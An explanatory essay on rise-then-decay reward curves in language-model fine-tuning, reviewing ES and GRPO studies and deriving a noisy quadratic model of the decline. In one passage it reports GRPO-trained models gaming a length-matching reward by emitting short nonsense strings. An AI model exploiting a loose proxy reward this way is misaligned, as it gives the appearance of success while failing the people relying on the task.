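# Why reward can rise and then fall during fine-tuning, and how general the pattern is

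## What is a rise-then-decay reward curve?

A rise-then-decay reward curve shows a model's score rising, peaking and then falling during training while every training setting stays fixed. The pattern appears when researchers further train a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, so that it scores well on a particular task. Naively, one would expect the score to rise and then level off.

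In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K collection. Within about 500 updates, the reward rose fast, peaked and then fell towards a lower level. The problems, step size and other training settings stayed the same throughout, so the model was getting worse at the problems it was training on. Two quite different training methods produced this shape, so Liang and colleagues looked for a cause that the methods share.

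### Fine-tuning and reward

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights further after the main training has ended. In the experiments discussed here, the adjustment is guided by a reward, a number that a program or a second model assigns to each answer. For GSM8K, the program usually checks only the final number. When Liang and colleagues tested randomly altered models, they gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, also gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the required format, so a mean reward of 0.5 means something slightly different in the two papers.

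Training reward is the mean reward on the prompts used for training. Held-out reward is the mean reward on prompts not used for training. A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the quality we want, such as the output of a model that predicts which answers people will like. Checking the final number of a word problem is a close proxy for getting the problem right, but other proxies are much looser.

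### How evolution strategies update a model

Evolution strategies (ES) try out random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that scored better. One update goes like this:

1. Draw N random vectors ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each with one normally distributed entry per weight. N is the population size.
2. Multiply each vector by σ, the perturbation scale, and add it to the current weights θ. This gives N perturbed models.
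3. Run each perturbed model on the training prompts and record its mean reward rᵢ.
4. Move θ by an average of the perturbations, weighted by reward.

In symbols, with α as the step size:

θ′ = θ + (α / Nσ) · Σ rᵢ εᵢ

This procedure doesn't require working out how each weight contributed to the reward, which takes much of the computation in ordinary training. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, with a population of only 30. Earlier work on far smaller networks had used populations of 10,000 or more.

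Their version replaces the raw rewards with z-scores. From each reward one subtracts the population's mean, then divides by the population's standard deviation:

θ′ = θ + (α / N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ, where Zᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

α now includes the factor 1/σ. Normalising the rewards changes how the method behaves. If every perturbed model scores exactly 0.7, the raw rule still moves the weights in a random direction, because the random vectors do not cancel perfectly. Subtracting the mean reward fixes this. Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem, because the update is then about the same size whether the perturbed models' rewards differ a lot or hardly at all.

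Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out the extreme case of only two random directions. They tested each direction forwards and backwards and used the difference in reward. Z-scoring turns any gap between the two differences, however small, into equal and opposite weights whose size doesn't depend on the gap. Without z-scoring, updates shrink as the differences shrink.

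ES aims to maximise the expected reward of the perturbed models, which is an average over points around θ (*Beyond the Best Guess*, 2026). The reward at θ itself may be higher or lower than this average.

### How GRPO updates a model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples answers at random while keeping the model's weights fixed. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *DeepSeekMath*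 (2024) introduced the method. Its main appeal was that it needed fewer computing resources, because it used the group's average in place of the second trained model that an older method required.

The training program then computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the objective fastest. It makes each token (a word or fragment of a word) more likely if it belongs to an answer with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. A clip limits how far this can go. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer, and let A be the advantage. The method maximises the average of

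min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A )

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With c = 0.2, a common choice, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad answer none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Many versions also subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original model's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose success made GRPO standard, reports 16 answers per question and a small penalty coefficient of 0.001. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed the penalty to get a clean comparison with ES.

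GRPO optimizes this clipped surrogate objective directly and the task reward only indirectly, so Liang and colleagues re-scored the model on the whole training set at every iteration instead of relying on the rewards collected during training. This makes their GRPO curve easier to interpret.

### Steep directions, flat directions and noise

If a model has just two weights, we can draw every pair of values as a point on a map, with the reward as the height of the ground there. In this example, the high ground is a long, narrow ridge that runs east to west. From the crest, a small step north or south takes you down a steep side, while a step of the same length east or west barely changes your height. The ridge still has a highest point somewhere along it.

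Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as one moves in a given direction. Close to the top, the height is roughly

J = J\* − ½ (λ₁x² + λ₂y²)

where J\* is the maximum, x and y are the distances from it across and along the ridge, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the curvatures. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.01, a displacement of 0.5 across the ridge costs 0.125 in reward, and the same displacement along it costs 0.00125. The direction across the ridge is stiff and the direction along it is flat. A real model has billions of weights, and a direction is then a recipe for changing all of them at once in fixed proportions. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the reward, contains the curvature in every such direction.

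ES estimates the uphill direction from a few dozen random trials, and GRPO from a few sampled answers, so each update is partly right and partly noise. On the stiff slope, a strong pull back to the crest quickly corrects the random steps. Along the flat direction there is almost no pull, so they accumulate. The loss of reward from a single flat direction is trivial, but the losses from a great many might add up to a visible drop. Liang and colleagues base their explanation on this idea. Whether it works in detail depends on how strong the noise is and how many directions are only nearly flat.

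The noise in ES is large. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) analysed the z-scored update on an idealised landscape, a plain slope with no curvature. On average, the update moves α uphill and about α√(d/N) sideways, where d is the number of weights and N is the population size. For 1.5 billion weights and a population of 30, the sideways movement is roughly 7,000 times the uphill movement. Sideways steps don't change the reward on a plain slope, but they may on a curved landscape.

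### Four curves that look alike

Rise-then-decay in the strict sense, the main subject here, is a rise and then a fall in training reward, the score the model is trained to increase on its training prompts. Held-out reward may fall too, as it did when Liang and colleagues trained with ES on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target by combining given numbers with arithmetic.

Overfitting can produce a similar curve in held-out reward, because the model learns peculiarities of the training prompts that do not carry over to other prompts, but the training reward holds steady or keeps rising. Overfitting is a plausible explanation whenever the training set is as small as 100 or 200 problems, as it often is in this literature. It cannot by itself explain a falling training reward, since memorising the training problems raises that reward.

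When the reward only loosely tracks answer quality, the reward curve can look healthy while the answers get worse. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, and some of their GRPO runs with little or no KL penalty produced short strings of nonsense symbols. The decline shows up only if someone reads the answers or scores them another way.

Finally, a model can keep its new skill and lose old ones. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with ES. Accuracy on the puzzle levelled off after about 200 iterations, but accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common-sense sentence completion, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. Hoy and colleagues trained a larger model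 on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and ended at 78.3% under GRPO. But on a test of instruction-following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Researchers disagree about how general this forgetting is. Ba and colleagues found that ES mostly preserved performance on other tasks in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and they suspect that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set. In either case, a drop on HellaSwag is not evidence that reward on Countdown rises and then decays. The two effects might still share a cause, because moving the weights in a direction that doesn't change reward on an arithmetic puzzle may still change performance on other tasks.

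### Telling a peak from an accident

The shape of a training reward curve can depend on which model is plotted. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and compared the current model with its perturbed copies. By update 500, the copies scored several standard deviations below the current model, which had been improving for nearly the whole run. A plot of the copies' average reward could therefore flatten or fall while the current model is still improving.

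Smoothing can also mislead. Ba and colleagues report GSM8K rewards for a half-billion-parameter model with a population of 8: 0.478 after 100 updates, 0.461 after 200 and 0.442 after 300. Each figure is a running average with a smoothing weight of 0.99, which covers roughly the last hundred updates. If the decline was steady, the unsmoothed reward at the end was nearer 0.42 than 0.44. This kind of smoothing cannot make a steadily rising series fall, but it can flatten a brief peak or shift it later. It can also make a run of lucky batches look like a gradual rise and fall.

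The shaded band around those curves shows how much the reward fluctuated within a run, not how much it would differ in a second run. Measuring that takes several seeds, meaning repeat runs with different random numbers. Qiu and colleagues ran four per setting in their conciseness experiment. The final reward varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008 under ES and 0.038 to 0.062 under GRPO. A gap of 0.05 between two GRPO runs therefore means very little, though it would be remarkable between two ES runs. Averaging over seeds can hide the rise and fall, because peaks that come at different times blur into a plateau.

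Some declines are too large for any of this to matter. Cho and Han used two perturbation pairs and z-scoring, and saw accuracy collapse towards zero for three model sizes on two tasks, with three seeds each. The accuracy of the more capable models rose briefly first.

A smaller decline may be noise if each point on the curve averages only a few prompts. A reward averaged over B right-or-wrong answers moves in steps of 1/B, so with 16 prompts one changed answer shifts it by about 0.06. If each point uses a fresh batch and the true accuracy is 70%, sampling alone gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.11 with 16 prompts, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 2,000. Scoring the same full training set every time, as Liang and colleagues did for GRPO, removes this source of variation.

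Scatter is most misleading when someone picks out the highest point. If a run has levelled off and gives 500 independent readings with a scatter of 0.05, the best reading will typically lie about 0.15 above the true level, and everything after it will look like decay. Liang and colleagues warn of this "winner's curse" in selecting the best of many perturbed models, and it applies equally to selecting the best moment in a run. A fairer method is to locate the peak on one set of prompts and measure its height on another.

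A short run can hide a rise-then-decay pattern, because a run that ends before reward peaks shows only the rise. Liang and colleagues followed their Countdown runs for about 2,000 updates, while Cho and Han stopped at 200. Tables can also hide a decline. Abdi and colleagues compare ES with GRPO across tasks by listing each run's peak validation accuracy, which doesn't show how far accuracy fell afterwards.

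## Which experiments first reported the pattern in language models?

The claim that rise-then-decay is a general feature of fine-tuning comes from two sets of training runs that Liang and colleagues published in January 2026. One set compared ES with GRPO on GSM8K. The other ran only ES, on Countdown, for about four times as long.

Liang and colleagues name two earlier reports of progress reversing during training. In deep reinforcement learning, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood (2023) described policy collapse, in which an agent's returns improve and then deteriorate under extended training. In supervised learning, Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022) analysed the "edge of stability", a regime in which the training loss goes up and down from step to step.

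Abdi and colleagues nearly reported the same pattern that month. They fine-tuned models with ES and GRPO on four tasks, including GSM8K and Countdown, partly because they thought earlier work had neglected how models degrade during continued training. But they mainly studied the loss of other abilities. Liang and colleagues showed that the task reward itself fell under two different methods, and proposed one cause for both.

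Even so, they mostly wanted to explain why ES can tune billions of weights with only about 30 perturbed models, and most of their experiments address that question rather than the decay. This may be why they describe the training runs so briefly.

### GSM8K with both methods

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, using ES with populations of 10, 20 and 30, and GRPO with groups of 8, 12 and 30 answers per problem. Under ES, the time of the peak and the depth of the fall both changed systematically with population size. They describe the GRPO curves as "qualitatively similar, though noisier" and call the GRPO runs "motivating", so they seem to have treated those runs more as a reason to look for a common cause than as a test of one.

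The paper shows the results only as plotted curves, without numbers for when reward peaked, how high it got or where it ended. It also reports that, before fine-tuning, the same model solved 80% of a pool of 320 GSM8K training problems when it always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). If the 100 problems were about as hard and the prompts were similar, reward could rise by at most about 0.2, or twenty problems.

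The reward has so little room to rise that random variation in scoring matters. Even on a fixed set of 100 problems, the answers vary between scorings if the model samples them at random. At 80% accuracy, one sampled answer per problem would give the reward a standard deviation of up to 0.04, a fifth of the available rise. Liang and colleagues don't report how they generated the answers for these curves, so the roughness of the GRPO curves could come from the training, the scoring or both.

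The case for a shared cause depends on the GRPO runs, because a decline under ES alone might be peculiar to perturbing weights. But a GRPO run can go wrong in more ways than an ES run. The task reward can fall even while the surrogate objective improves, and Liang and colleagues note that the effective objective can shift as the model's answers change.

GRPO is also sensitive to its settings. Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and KL penalty separately for each model, and found that the reinforcement-learning methods made little progress when these were poorly chosen. A decline in reward at a single, unstated learning rate could therefore mean that the rate was too high.

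### Countdown with held-out problems

Liang and colleagues ran ES on Countdown for 2,000 updates with populations of 10, 20 and 30. At all three population sizes, reward on both the training puzzles and the held-out puzzles rose rapidly, peaked and then declined. With larger populations, reward peaked higher, began to decline later and fell less.

This dependence on population size is the best clue to the cause. According to the formula from Dailey and colleagues, raising the population from 10 to 30 cuts the sideways part of a z-scored update by a factor of about 1.7 and leaves the uphill part unchanged. If overfitting to the training puzzles caused the decline, less noisy updates should make it start at the same time or sooner. It started later with the larger population, which fits an explanation based on noise.

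Three settings over such a narrow range are still weak evidence. If each curve is a single run, chance alone would put the three peaks in order of population size one time in six. The runs also can't show whether a population of 300 would prevent the decline or only delay it past update 2,000.

The training and held-out curves fell together, meaning the model got worse both at the puzzles it was training on and at puzzles it had never trained on. This helps to rule out plain overfitting, which would have separated the two curves. It looks like general damage to the model's puzzle-solving ability, which many faults could cause, including a step size that is too large for the later part of the run.

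Some overfitting may have occurred alongside the decay. The published plots mark the training axis up to 0.8 and the held-out axis up to 0.6, which suggests the model did better on the training puzzles. Such a gap is normal and may have opened early. If it was about the same at the end of training as when reward peaked, overfitting contributed little to the decline.

For GSM8K there is no held-out curve, so nobody can make this comparison from the published results.

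### Missing settings

Liang and colleagues don't state the step size, the perturbation scale σ, the number of seeds or whether they normalised the rewards in either set of runs. For GRPO they also omit the learning rate, the sampling temperature and any KL penalty. For Countdown they don't name the model or give the number of training puzzles. The paper has no link to code for the runs.

They documented their one-step perturbation tests far more carefully than their training runs, including the number format, the maximum answer length and the random seeds. Someone could repeat the tests fairly closely, but would have to guess how to repeat the training runs.

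The best guess is that Liang and colleagues used the recipe Qiu and colleagues had published a few months earlier, perhaps changing only the population size. The two papers share three authors, including both lead authors. For every Countdown experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005, z-scored rewards and greedy decoding, and they released their code.

However, the update rule they print uses raw rewards. They call it a "naive version" of the algorithm, but the only refinement they mention is averaging each model's reward over a group of prompts. The choice between raw and z-scored rewards matters for a late decline, because z-scoring keeps the updates large even when the perturbed models all score about the same.

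The value of σ matters too. In the perturbation tests on GSM8K with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 63% of random changes raised the score at σ = 0.0003, 44% did at 0.001, and none of the 240 did at 0.003. Dailey and colleagues found that training can still make progress when every perturbed model scores worse than the current one, but a run at 0.003 would explore a very different part of the reward landscape from a run at 0.0003.

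The Countdown model in Liang and colleagues' runs is unnamed, so it may have started with almost no skill at the puzzle or with a good deal of it. Under Qiu and colleagues' recipe, accuracy on the puzzle rose from 0.7% to 37.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 31.2% to 66.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

It is also unclear whether the ES training curves show the current model's reward or the average reward of its perturbed copies. That average could fall while the current model improves. This is less of a concern for Countdown because researchers normally run held-out tests on the current model, though Liang and colleagues don't confirm that they did.

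Rounding errors are another possible cause. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues' program adds a random change to the weights, scores the model and then subtracts the same change. In a low-precision number format, the subtraction may not restore the original weights exactly. In a run of 2,000 updates with a population of 30, the program would add and subtract changes 60,000 times.

Liang and colleagues knew about this problem. In their perturbation tests, they restored the weights exactly and checked for drift, but they don't report whether the training runs had the same safeguard. Rounding is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the errors would build up faster with larger populations, whereas the larger populations decayed later. GRPO, which doesn't add and subtract random changes, also showed a decline.

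### How far the claim of generality reaches

Liang and colleagues make a broad claim. They write that curves of this shape "arise generically under fixed stochasticity", meaning whenever the noise settings stay constant, and that the pattern is not tied to one task, evaluation protocol or family of benchmarks. Their published training runs cover much less:

| Task | Training runs | Model | Reward curves |
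|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ES and GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Training only |
| Countdown | ES | Not stated | Training and held-out |
| ARC-C | None published | – | None |
| WinoGrande | None published | – | None |

Liang and colleagues write that the Countdown curves closely mirror those on GSM8K, ARC-C (multiple-choice science questions) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two options completes a sentence). But for ARC-C and WinoGrande they present only tests in which they changed the weights once, scored the model and restored it. These tests don't track the model during training, so they can't show a rise or a decay. The published evidence therefore covers two arithmetic tasks and one identified model.

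They also write that the decay depends strongly on σ and population size under ES, and on temperature and group size under GRPO. They cite the GSM8K curves in support, but those curves vary only the population and group sizes. The effects of σ and temperature follow from their noise model, and they show no training runs that test these effects.

In their abstract they are more careful, writing that reward "often" rises, peaks and degrades. They don't report how often it didn't follow this pattern. They would take a run without decay as a sign that the landscape lacks the necessary mix of steep and flat directions, or that the noise was already controlled. Unless someone measures the curvature or the noise separately, the explanation fits runs both with and without decay, so collecting more curves that decay does little to test it.

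Several of the paper's authors work at Cognizant AI Lab, part of the IT company Cognizant, and the lab's publicity has been inconsistent about the decay. Its February announcement, *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), presents the paper as a theory of why ES scales. It doesn't mention the decay and lists "stable optimization dynamics" among the strengths of ES.

A month later, Cognizant AI Lab published *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary for a wider audience. The lab describes the pattern as consistent across methods and the drops in performance as "natural, not necessarily a failure". It also mentions Llama models among those tested, although the paper has results only for Qwen2.5. Neither post adds a training curve from a language model.

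Later researchers have mostly cited the paper for its account of the landscape. Hoy and colleagues use it to help explain why small populations suffice, and Dailey and colleagues, who work at the same lab, cite it for the many directions in which a pretrained model can improve. Dailey and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 Countdown puzzles with a population of 30, and its reward rose through nearly all of the 500 updates. That run was a quarter as long as Liang and colleagues' Countdown runs, so it may have ended before the reward peaked.

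## How can constant noise make reward rise and then fall?

Constant noise can make reward rise and then fall if the early gains come faster than the losses from noise. Liang and colleagues show this with a small mathematical model in which the reward has one rounded peak and every update adds the same amount of noise. The model contains no prompts or answers. It can show that noise is enough to produce the curve, but not that noise produced it in any real run.

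### The noisy update

The model sets the reward to

J(θ) = 1 − ½ θᵀCθ

Here θ is the displacement of the weights from their best values, so the reward is 1 when θ = 0. C is the Hessian with its sign flipped, which makes all the curvatures positive or zero. With two weights and suitable axes, θᵀCθ is λ₁x² + λ₂y², as on the ridge described earlier.

The slope of this reward is −Cθ. Each update takes a step along the slope and adds noise:

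θ′ = θ − αCθ + α(σ/√N) ε

The vector ε is drawn again at every step, and its entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The noise in the slope therefore has variance σ²/N in every direction, so a larger population makes it weaker. The values of α, σ and N never change. The step size must be small enough that α times the largest curvature stays below 2, or each update overshoots the peak by more than the last.

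Whether ES and GRPO really add noise of equal strength in every direction is a matter for measurement, and the model simply assumes it.

### One direction at a time

Because C is symmetric, we can choose axes along which the curvatures don't mix. Rotating the axes doesn't change the statistics of the noise, so the update splits into a separate equation for each direction:

x′ = ax + bξ, where a = 1 − αλ and b = ασ/√N

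Each step multiplies the displacement x by a, which pulls it towards zero, and then adds a random amount of typical size b. After t steps from a starting point x₀, the average displacement is

mₜ = aᵗx₀

The variance follows a similar rule. Each step multiplies the existing variance by a² and adds b², so the variance grows until the two effects balance:

vₜ = v∞(1 − a²ᵗ), where v∞ = b² / (1 − a²) = ασ² / (Nλ(2 − αλ))

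The variance settles after roughly 1/(αλ) steps, at a much larger value in a flat direction than in a stiff one. If λ is zero, there is no pull and the variance grows by b² per step forever.

A direction reduces the reward by ½λx², and the average of x² is m² + v. Adding up all the directions gives the expected reward:

E[Jₜ] = 1 − ½ Σ λᵢ(mᵢ² + vᵢ)

With the formulas for m and v put in, this becomes a final level plus a sum of fading exponentials:

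E[Jₜ] = J∞ + Σ Aᵢaᵢ²ᵗ, where Aᵢ = ½λᵢ(vᵢ,∞ − xᵢ,₀²)

J∞ = 1 − (ασ²/2N) Σ 1/(2 − αλᵢ)

J∞ is the noise floor, the level at which reward settles. The sums include only directions with some curvature. If A is negative, the parameters start further from the optimum along that direction than the noise would keep them, so reward improves as they move closer. If A is positive, they start closer than the noise would keep them, so the noise pushes them away and lowers the reward.

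### When the curve has a peak

Suppose there are just two curvatures, one stiff and one flat. Write A₁ and A₂ for the stiff and flat terms, and γ = −2 ln(1 − αλ) for the rate at which each term fades, which is about 2αλ for small steps. If A₁ is negative and A₂ is positive, setting the rate of change of the expected reward to zero gives

t_peak = ln( γ₁|A₁| / γ₂A₂ ) / (γ₁ − γ₂)

For a clear peak, the two rates must be well separated. If every direction had the same curvature, all the terms would fade at the same rate and the expected reward could only move one way. The noise must also persist, because if it died away as the model improved, nothing would cause the later fall. Finally, the stiff direction must start far from its optimum, while the flat one must start closer to its optimum than the noise will eventually push it.

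For reward to peak, A₁ and A₂ must have opposite signs, and γ₁|A₁| must be larger than γ₂A₂, meaning that gains must initially outpace losses. Liang and colleagues treat the first condition as enough, but if the second fails, the formula puts the peak at a negative time and reward falls from the first step.

They also write that a wider separation of time scales makes the peak come later. This is true if the separation widens because the flat direction gets flatter. If the stiff direction gets stiffer instead, the peak comes sooner, because the model uses up the easy gains faster.

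### A worked example

In this example, α = 0.1 and σ²/N = 0.02. One stiff direction (λ = 1) starts at a distance of 1 from its optimum, and 100 flat directions (λ = 0.01) start at theirs. The stiff direction initially lowers the reward by ½ × 1 × 1², so the reward starts at 0.5.

In the stiff direction, a = 0.9 and the variance settles at about 0.001. In each flat direction, a = 0.999 and the variance settles at about 0.1. The formulas then give γ₁ = 0.2107, A₁ = −0.4995, γ₂ = 0.0020 and, for the hundred flat directions together, A₂ = 0.0500. The peak time is

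t_peak = ln(1,051) / 0.2087 ≈ 33

The expected reward reaches 0.938 by step 10 and peaks at 0.996 near step 33. It then falls to 0.990 at step 100, 0.968 at step 500 and 0.956 at step 1,000, approaching a floor of 0.949. The fall is slower than the rise, taking about 350 steps after the peak to get halfway to the floor.

With N four times larger, the peak comes near step 40 at 0.999, and the floor is about 0.987.

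These are averages over many imaginary runs, but single runs would look much the same. Once the example has settled, its reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.007, much less than the fall of 0.046, because the random displacements in a hundred directions partly average out. If a single flat direction caused the whole fall, the variation between runs would be larger than the fall. So if noise in many directions causes the decay, repeat runs with different seeds should decline smoothly and at about the same time.

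The result in this example depends heavily on where the flat directions start. If each started 0.5 from its optimum instead of at it, the expected reward would begin at 0.375 and climb to the same final value of 0.949 without falling. A flat direction contributes to the decay only if it starts within about 0.32 of its optimum, a distance equal to the square root of the settled variance. Within that distance, the model has less reward to gain along the direction than the noise will remove.

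A pretrained model may well meet this condition. Its total shortfall in reward is at most 1, and if that shortfall is spread over many thousands of directions, improving any one of them would usually add very little reward. But the reward lost to noise in each direction may be tiny too, and Liang and colleagues don't measure either quantity.

### What sets the depth and the timing

For small steps, 2 − αλ is close to 2, so each curved direction reduces the final reward by about

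ασ² / (4N)

The reward eventually lost to noise in each direction doesn't depend on the curvature, λ. A random step lowers reward more in a stiff direction, in proportion to λ, but the pull towards the optimum also corrects the step faster, again in proportion to λ. In the worked example, the final loss is 0.00053 in the stiff direction and 0.00050 in each flat one.

So the number of curved directions determines how far reward falls, and their curvature determines when. Liang and colleagues point out that the variance in a flat direction ends up much larger than in a stiff one, and that it dominates the late decline. They are right about the timing, but a flat direction eventually lowers reward no more than a stiff one does. The flat directions dominate because there are many of them and because they lower reward after the gains have stopped.

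The table changes the worked example in one respect at a time.

| Change to the example | Peak step | Peak reward | Reward at step 500 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.949 |
| N four times larger | 40 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| α halved | 75 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| Flat curvature 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 44 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.949 |
| 1,000 flat directions instead of 100 | 22 | 0.973 | 0.683 | 0.499 |

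With 1,000 flat directions, training eventually loses all the reward it gained. If those directions are flatter, reward falls to the same level but takes ten times as long to get there. A researcher who stopped that run at step 500 would see reward fall from 0.999 to 0.995 and would probably call the run stable.

If a direction is perfectly flat, noise can move the weights along it indefinitely without changing the reward. Something close to this happens in ES. Hoy and colleagues found that the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original weights grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of updates, as it would in a random walk, while accuracy on the task improved.

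The late decay needs a large number of directions that are nearly, but not perfectly, flat. If only a few directions had curvature and the rest were perfectly flat, there would be little late decay. This is somewhat at odds with how Liang and colleagues use the idea of flatness. They argue that fine-tuning landscapes are "low-dimensional in curvature", with few directions that matter, and they use this to explain why ES works with small populations.

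Those directions must also be flat enough to respond much later than the stiff ones, yet curved enough for the damage to show before the run ends. After T updates, noise along a direction has caused only a small part of its eventual damage if the direction's curvature is well below 1/(2αT). In the worked example, that threshold is 0.01 for 500 updates. Finding out whether real models have a large group of directions in this range requires measuring their curvature.

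The table also shows the expected effect of population size. Quadrupling N cuts the fall to about a quarter, from 0.046 to 0.011, but delays the peak by only seven steps, because the peak time depends logarithmically on N. Reward still decays at the same rate γ₂, but towards a higher floor. This agrees in direction with the Countdown runs. Under the model, the fall in Countdown with a population of 300 should be about a tenth as deep as with a population of 30 and begin only slightly later.

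Halving α also halves the fall, but training takes about twice as long. This may be worthwhile late in a run, when there is little left to gain from speed.

Liang and colleagues checked their formula against simulations of the same kind of quadratic reward, with 16 stiff directions, 112 flatter ones and populations from 4 to 32. The curves matched, which confirms the algebra. They did not fit the formula to their language-model runs. For real models, they suggested measuring the final reward at several noise levels, then working out the number of curved directions from how steeply the reward drops as σ²/N rises. But they judged that real training runs seldom stay in one region or level off clearly enough for this to work, and they don't rely on it.

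### Where the model comes from

The noise floor comes from the theory of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training neural networks on random batches of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) studies SGD with a constant step size. The weights approach the optimum and then keep bouncing around it. The paper works out how far this bouncing spreads in order to use it to sample plausible parameter values for statistical models with little computation.

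They assumed that the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance everywhere near the optimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. Under these assumptions, SGD follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a centre. On a regression problem using wine-quality data, the predicted spread closely matched that of actual SGD.

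Mandt and colleagues divide a run into an early search, a fairly direct approach to the optimum and a final phase of bouncing around it. They warn that their assumptions often fail during the search. Their account of a single run includes no decline. Liang and colleagues add that different directions can be in different phases at once. The stiff directions may have finished approaching the optimum while the noise in the flat directions is still spreading out.

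The earlier theory also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than others. In a proof, Mandt and colleagues show that the expected final loss still depends on the total amount of noise and not on the curvature. In the notation used here, it is α/4 times the noise variance summed over all the curved directions. Liang and colleagues suggest that uneven noise could raise the final loss by shifting variance towards the stiff directions. For small steps, this shift shouldn't affect the final loss unless the total noise changes.

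Uneven noise can still make the decay negligible. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) derived the same formula for each direction, with exponential progress towards a "steady state risk", and allowed each direction its own noise level. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) gives an example of this model in which the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. If we change the worked example in the same way, keeping the stiff direction's noise and giving each flat direction a hundredth as much, the reward peaks at 0.9994 and ends at 0.9990, a fall too small to notice. The explanation therefore works only if the nearly flat directions receive plenty of noise despite their low curvature.

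Zhang and colleagues used their model to study how batch size affects training speed. They stress that a larger step size speeds up training but raises the final loss. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, has a similar effect. A typical momentum setting of 0.9 acts like a step ten times larger, so speed and final loss both rise about tenfold when steps are small.

Averaging the weights over recent steps lowers the final loss without slowing training, because random displacements in opposite directions cancel. But the average has to cover enough steps for the displacements to change direction. In a flat direction of the worked example, the displacement takes about 1,000 steps to change much, so a running average over roughly the last 100 steps removes only 9% of the extra loss it causes, while an average over roughly the last 1,000 removes half.

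### Crossing into a worse basin

Liang and colleagues suggest that noise might also carry the model out of one good region and into a worse one. This is a second possible source of late decline, which could act alongside the first. In terms of loss, where lower is better, a basin is a region from which smooth descent always leads to the same low point. The weights have to cross a barrier to get from one basin to another, and the update carries them uphill only when several random steps happen to push the same way.

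Let ΔL be the height of the barrier above the bottom of the starting basin. The noise intensity is ε = ασ²/(2N), where ε is now a single number and no longer the random vector. In one dimension, the average number of updates before an escape is about

K ≈ 2π / (α√(λ_b λ_p)) · exp(ΔL/ε)

where λ_b is the curvature at the bottom of the basin and λ_p is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. Physicists and chemists know this as the Eyring–Kramers law. Mandt and colleagues appeal to the same exponential dependence to argue that a deep basin can hold SGD for a very long time.

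Whether a run escapes its basin depends largely on the barrier-to-noise ratio, ΔL/ε. As a rough guide, escape within T updates becomes likely once the ratio falls to about ln T, which is 6.2 for 500 updates and 7.6 for 2,000. Liang and colleagues simulated a landscape with two basins for 5,000 updates. No run changed basin at a ratio of about 1,778, while 15% changed at least once at 5.9, and all of them did at 0.6.

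Population size affects basin hopping far more than it affects the noise floor. With the worked example's ε of 0.001, a barrier of 0.005 and curvatures of 1, an escape takes about 9,300 updates on average. If the population size N is four times larger, it takes about 30 billion.

This makes a single barrier an unlikely explanation for the Countdown runs, where reward declined at populations of 10, 20 and 30. Suppose a run with a population of 10 escaped after about 500 updates. With a population of 30 and the same step size and curvatures, the formula gives about 32,000 updates, far beyond the end of the experiment. The formula isn't accurate for barriers this low, and a landscape with many barriers of different heights could produce a more gradual effect. Still, the noise floor predicts a moderate change at each population size without assuming such a landscape.

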